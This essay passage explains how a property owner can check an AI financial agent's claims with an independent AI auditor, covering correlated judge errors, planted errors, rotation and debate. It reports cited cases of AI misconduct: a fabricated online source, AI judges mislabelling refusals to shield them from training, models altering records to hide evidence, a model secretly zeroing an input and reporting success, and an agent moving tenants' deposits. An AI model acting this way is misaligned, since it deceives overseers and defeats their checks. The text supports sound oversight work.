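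| The agent made no other such transfer this year | The bank's full list for the deposit account since 1 January | The list includes another transfer to a private company |

The agent's first answer also didn't mention permission, so she should ask which of her instructions, if any, allowed the transfer.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites two 2026 works on *claim-to-evidence ledgers*, which also check individual claims against supporting actions or evidence. A ledger is only as reliable as the records in it. For example, an email in which the company's manager asks for money shows that he asked, but not that the company was short of cash.

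The agent may even have written the record. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes a test in which OpenAI asked a model to find the names and IDs of large lakes online. The model instead found the answer using Python, then uploaded a file to the internet to cite as its source. Anyone who followed the link would have found a page that matched the answer.

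Checking five claims at fifteen minutes each takes an hour and a quarter, so she should do it only for large or unusual transactions. A second AI could look up many of the records for her. Some of the claims are predictions with a date, and she only has to wait to check those. If the $35,000 isn't back on 31 October, she can take away the agent's access to the deposit account without first deciding whether the reason it gave was the real one.

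## Using a second AI as an independent auditor

Checking five of the agent's claims takes the owner more than an hour, and each quarter she has time to check only 120 of the 40,000 transactions. An *auditing AI* is a second AI system that examines the holdings and answers to her instead of to the agent. It can read all 40,000 transactions. Her random sample would almost certainly miss a single ruinous transfer, but an auditing AI that recognises 90 percent of bad transactions would have a 90 percent chance of catching it. The auditing AI can also make comparisons that aren't possible with a small sample, such as searching for an invoice that two of her property companies both paid.

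But an auditing AI is also a language model with a long, tedious reading job, and agents given such jobs in OverclaimBench left files unread in two thirds of the runs. The surrounding software should therefore give the auditor transactions in small batches and require an entry for each transaction. An ordinary program can then confirm that there are 40,000 entries, but not that the auditor judged the transactions well.

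### The parts of independence

An auditor is useful to the extent that it doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes. Whether it repeats them depends on its model family, the evidence it reads, who instructs and pays for it, and its contact with the agent. A problem with any one of these can make the audit fail, even if the other three are sound. The $35,000 that the agent moved out of the tenants' deposit account is an example.

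Suppose the auditor runs on the same model as the agent, but has its own instructions, its own access to the bank's records and no contact with the agent. The agent moved the money because it misread a clause in the leases as allowing loans between the owner's companies. The auditor misreads the clause in the same way and approves the transfer.

An auditor from another developer might read the clause correctly, but it won't help if its only evidence is the agent's report and dashboard. Both show $90,000 in the deposit account, so the auditor reports that the figures agree, as they did in Madoff's paperwork.

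Even if the auditor has the bank's records, the agent may still write its instructions. If the agent instructs it to confirm that every payment went to a known recipient, the transfer to the private company passes, because the company is on the list of known recipients. An AI auditor has no fee to lose, but it can be replaced. An agent that controls the budget may replace an auditor that raises many questions with a cheaper one that raises few, and sincerely count this as a saving. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) applies the same principle to developers: the team that tunes agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting their misconduct.

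Finally, suppose everything else is in order, but the auditor asks the agent about each odd payment during the audit. The agent replies that one transfer was a short-term liquidity measure, and the auditor marks it as explained.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An auditor from a different company can still share many of the agent's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

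A model that grades another's answers without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own maker. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 percent against the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent. All nine judges in that study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

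Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means the errors were independent and 1 means the judges always erred together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The study doesn't identify the cause.

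The effect on an audit is easy to calculate. If two auditors each miss a share *s* of the problems, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

*s*² + *rs*(1 − *s*)

Suppose two auditors each miss 10 percent of problems. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of problems get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent do, so adding the second auditor roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them to a tenth. The same calculation applies to an agent and a single auditor. If each misreads 10 percent of leases, both will misread 1 percent of all leases if their errors are independent and 5.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5. The auditor would then miss 10 percent of the agent's misreadings in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

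Hossain and colleagues express the same loss as a number of independent judges. A group of *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Their main group had ten judges, made by prompting each of five small models in two different styles. Its average correlation was 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. If the average correlation is 0.5, a group is never worth more than two independent judges, however large it is. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

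Leading models and small, freely downloadable ones shared fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a majority vote of five of them and six leading models was slightly less accurate than the three models from different companies alone (91.5 against 93.3 percent). The owner could use a small model as an extra reader whose alarms the main auditor checks. Choosing a different type of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another kind of AI judge, tended to be wrong in the same places.

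Having auditors draw on different evidence seems to matter more than adding auditors. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied AI checks on payments and found that varying the sources of evidence gave better protection than adding votes.

### An AI judge that gave too much credit

An auditor can read the right record and still accept a claim that the record doesn't support. In their study of coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI judge to decide whether an agent's log supported the claims in its report when simple text matching couldn't settle the question. To test the judge, they assessed 99 of these claims by hand without looking at its verdicts. They found 63 unsupported, and the judge had accepted 37 of those. In one unsupported claim, the agent said it had sent its changes to a shared server, but the log ended with a command that only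 displays their status.

The judge made the opposite mistake, rejecting a claim that the human accepted, only seven times, so its errors mostly favoured the agent. In this sample, the human agreed with 26 of its 33 rejections but only 29 of its 66 approvals. An owner should take an auditor's objections more seriously than its approvals, just as she believes her agent more readily when it reports a problem.

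The researchers deliberately drew claims from each type of verdict, so the sample doesn't have the same mix as ordinary reports, and 37 out of 63 is not a general error rate. Many of the claims were also hard to judge. In an earlier round that allowed "partial" as an answer, the human chose it 77 percent of the time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich thought the disagreement was so serious that they based no conclusions on the judge's count of unsupported claims.

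### Judges that protected another model

A judge may also give a wrong verdict because of what the verdict will be used for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies published by Anthropic, showed AI judges 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction to support mass surveillance or to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judges only had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, and the right answer was always no.

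When the researchers told the judges that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 trials. When they said a "yes" would have that effect, its error rate fell to 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the other label to protect the behaviour. Judges from four other developers gave wrong labels in 1 to 14 percent of trials.

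The same thing happened with agents that ran a whole audit and then labelled the result. Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits when an accurate label would have removed the refusal. When the consequence was reversed, three auditing models mislabelled none of their 30 audits.

Lynch and colleagues' experiments show that information about consequences can change a model's verdict on the same evidence, so the owner shouldn't tell her auditor that she will replace the agent if three more errors turn up. The researchers deliberately searched for such failures, and they chose refusals that Claude models tend to see as morally important. The lower rates for other developers' models therefore don't show that those models are more reliable in general. The experiments also don't show that an auditor would cover for an agent that had lent out tenants' deposits, which few models would regard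 as a moral stand.

Narrower questions also helped. When the researchers defined exactly what counted as following instructions, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, although it then gave no usable label in 75.6 percent of trials, mostly because it declined. So the owner should ask "Did any money leave the deposit account other than as a refund to a tenant?" rather than "Did the agent handle the deposits responsibly?" She should also accept "cannot tell" as an answer and investigate those cases herself. In the experiments, offering an explicit option to decline prevented many wrong labels, but not all of them.

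### More alarms than the owner can check

An auditor that reads everything will also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transactions are bad, and the auditor catches 90 percent of the bad ones but flags 2 percent of the good ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 is true.

At the same rates, the owner's 40,000 transactions would produce 36 true alarms and about 800 false ones. Checking them at three minutes each would take her 42 hours, and she has six. If the auditor flagged only 0.1 percent of the good transactions, she would have 76 alarms to check, which would take less than four hours. To get closer to that rate, she can require the auditor to compare each suspicious payment with an invoice, lease or bank record before it raises an alarm.

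She could also choose to act only when two auditors flag the same transaction. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 32 of the 40 bad transactions and only 16 good ones. If both their false alarms and their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would both flag 34 bad transactions but about 410 good ones. Shared errors therefore make the auditors' agreement less useful, whether they approve a transaction or flag it.

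### Setting up the audit

The owner should give the auditor its own read-only login. The auditor needs records directly from her banks and brokers, along with the copy of the log that the agent can't reach, and it should save its findings where the agent can't edit them. Lynch and colleagues show the risk of letting an AI system change records. In one of their simulations, the founder of a failing company asked an AI system to tidy the company's files, including a line that recorded a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered records in ways that could hide evidence against him in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.

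The auditor should work through the outside records before it sees the agent's account of them. From the bank's list alone, it would note that $35,000 left the deposit account on 12 September and that the recipient was not a tenant. The software saves that note with the date before giving the auditor the agent's report. An auditor that read the report first might look for reasons to believe it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar problem in two of the five pairs of models tested. The judges checked answers much less often once they had another model's criticism to read, because they summarised its claims instead of verifying them.

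The owner can measure how many errors the auditor catches by having an adviser plant some in the auditor's copy of the records. If the auditor finds 40 of 50 planted errors, it has caught 80 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. The average may also hide a weakness with one type of error. For example, if the auditor found all 25 duplicate invoice payments but only 15 of 25 payments from the wrong account, it would be unreliable for protecting the tenants' deposits.

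The adviser has to change every copied record that a planted payment would affect, including the bank's list. Otherwise the auditor can find the payment just by noticing that it appears in only one place. He should also remove some items, for instance by deleting a loan from the agent's report while leaving its interest payments in the bank's list. Neither AI should know which errors he planted. Even so, the auditor will probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones, because the adviser can plant only the kinds he has thought of.

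With two auditors, the owner can also estimate how many errors both missed, applying a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the first auditor finds 30 real errors and the second finds 20, with 15 in common. The second found half of the first's 30, so if the two work independently, it probably found about half of all the errors. Since it found 20, the total would be about 40. Together they found 35 different errors, which leaves an estimated 5 unseen.

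Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If there are another 20 errors of a kind that neither auditor can recognise, the true total is 60 and 25 remain unseen, but the calculation still gives 5. She should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. However, it will be too high if the auditors divided the work between them, because they will find few of the same errors.

Regulators often rotate staff to keep them from adopting the assumptions of the firms they oversee, and Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating AI overseers too. The owner could change auditors every two or three quarters and have the new one re-examine part of the previous quarter. Switching to a new version of the same model may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training shared more errors than different models did on average. After each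 change, the adviser should plant errors again, because the earlier catch rate applies only to the previous auditor.

Each finding should name the account, the date, the amount, the rule the auditor thinks the agent broke, and the record that shows it. The owner can check "$35,000 to a private company on 12 September, no matching refund" against the bank's list in a few minutes, but "concerns about the handling of deposits" is useless to her.

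### When the auditor and the agent disagree

The record should settle a disagreement between the two AIs, regardless of which is newer or argues better. If the bank's list shows no payment on 12 September, the auditor was wrong, and the owner adds one to its count of false alarms. If the list shows the payment, her written instructions should show whether she had allowed it.

She shouldn't ask the two systems to talk until they agree, because the one that was right may switch to the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges discuss their answers. When the panel members were alike, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

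Once the auditor has recorded its own findings, it can ask the agent precise questions. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with an experiment, secretly replaced its input with zeros, and reported a successful run. When the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved input and whether the summary left out any changes, the model admitted what it had done. This was one conversation, and in a variant of the scenario the same model changed records to mislead a reviewer, so the auditor still needs to check the agent's answers.

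Some disagreements are urgent enough to stop the agent before anyone knows which side is right. The owner should choose these in advance, when neither system can influence the choice:

| Disagreement | What settles it | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Money left the deposit account, but not as a refund | The bank's list and the leases | The agent loses access to that account |
| The bank shows a transfer that the log does not | The bank's login records | The agent loses access to that account |
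| The report may omit a loan, guarantee or pledge | A written reply from the lender | The agent can sign no new contracts |
| A stake is worth $2.0 million or $1.4 million | An independent valuer | The agent continues, and the report shows both values |
| A repair cost $200 more than the quote | The invoice | The agent continues |

Idowu and colleagues recommend a similar scale, from closer scrutiny when confidence is low to sanctions when it is high. A stop triggered by a false alarm may block a mortgage payment and make the owner default, so scheduled payments to known lenders and insurers should continue. When only one alarm in 23 is true, a stop that costs $1,000 in delays is worthwhile only if it would save more than about $23,000 when the alarm is true.

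### Whether the auditor's report is just one more AI summary

The owner wanted an auditor because she couldn't trust an AI's summary without checking it, but the auditor's report is also an AI's summary. By the same reasoning, she needs another auditor to check that report, and so on without end.

Extra auditors don't solve this if they share errors. Suppose each misses 10 percent of problems, and the misses of any two auditors have a correlation of 0.5. In one standard model of shared errors, the beta-binomial, two auditors together miss 5.5 percent, three miss 3.9 percent and four miss 3.0 percent. Each extra auditor catches fewer additional problems than the one before, and the owner still has to trust the last report.

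One reply is that an auditor's finding can be much easier to check than to produce. It may take the auditor hours to discover that $35,000 went to the wrong place, but the owner can confirm it from one line of a bank statement. She doesn't need to trust the auditor for that, because she can read the statement herself instead of relying on another summary.

The owner can check a problem the auditor reports against the relevant record, but no single record can confirm that there are no hidden debts. To be sure, the owner would have to repeat the whole search. Planting errors helps the owner measure how often the auditor misses things, but only for the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. Some checks are also as hard as the original decision. For example, judging whether a structured note was worth $500,000 takes the same skill as deciding whether to buy it.

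Another reply is to have two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. Suppose the agent reports total payments for the quarter and an opponent says the total is wrong. The agent splits the 40,000 payments into two halves and gives a total for each, and the opponent says which half contains the error. After at most 16 splits, one payment is left, and the owner can settle the dispute by looking it up. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the general result, which Irving and colleagues proved in 2018. If both sides argue as well as possible, a judge with limited computing time can answer any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a far larger class than the judge could answer alone.

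Real debates are less reliable. In the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, people chose between two statements on an unfamiliar topic, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). Groups of people whose votes carried different weights did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

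*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares an owner who reads only her agent's explanation to people in earlier experiments who had a single adviser. It notes that these people often erred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. However, the advisers had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which a real agent presumably does less often, so the experiments may exaggerate the benefit of debate.

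Elasky and colleagues removed that handicap. One model answered a coding or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judges' scores in three of five pairs of models, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so the owner may need only one independent critique, without rebuttals.

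Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that the owner can't leave the judging of a debate to another AI. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be chance. Weaker AI judges gained little in most settings, and larger panels of them did no better. Human judges gained more but were still wrong 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The owner's main advantage over them is that she has a bank statement to consult, which they did not.

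She loses that advantage when no record exists. Suppose she wants to know whether the agent ever promised a tenant by phone that he could leave early. The opponent can say it probably did and the agent can deny it, but neither has evidence to settle it, so her best option is to ask the tenant.
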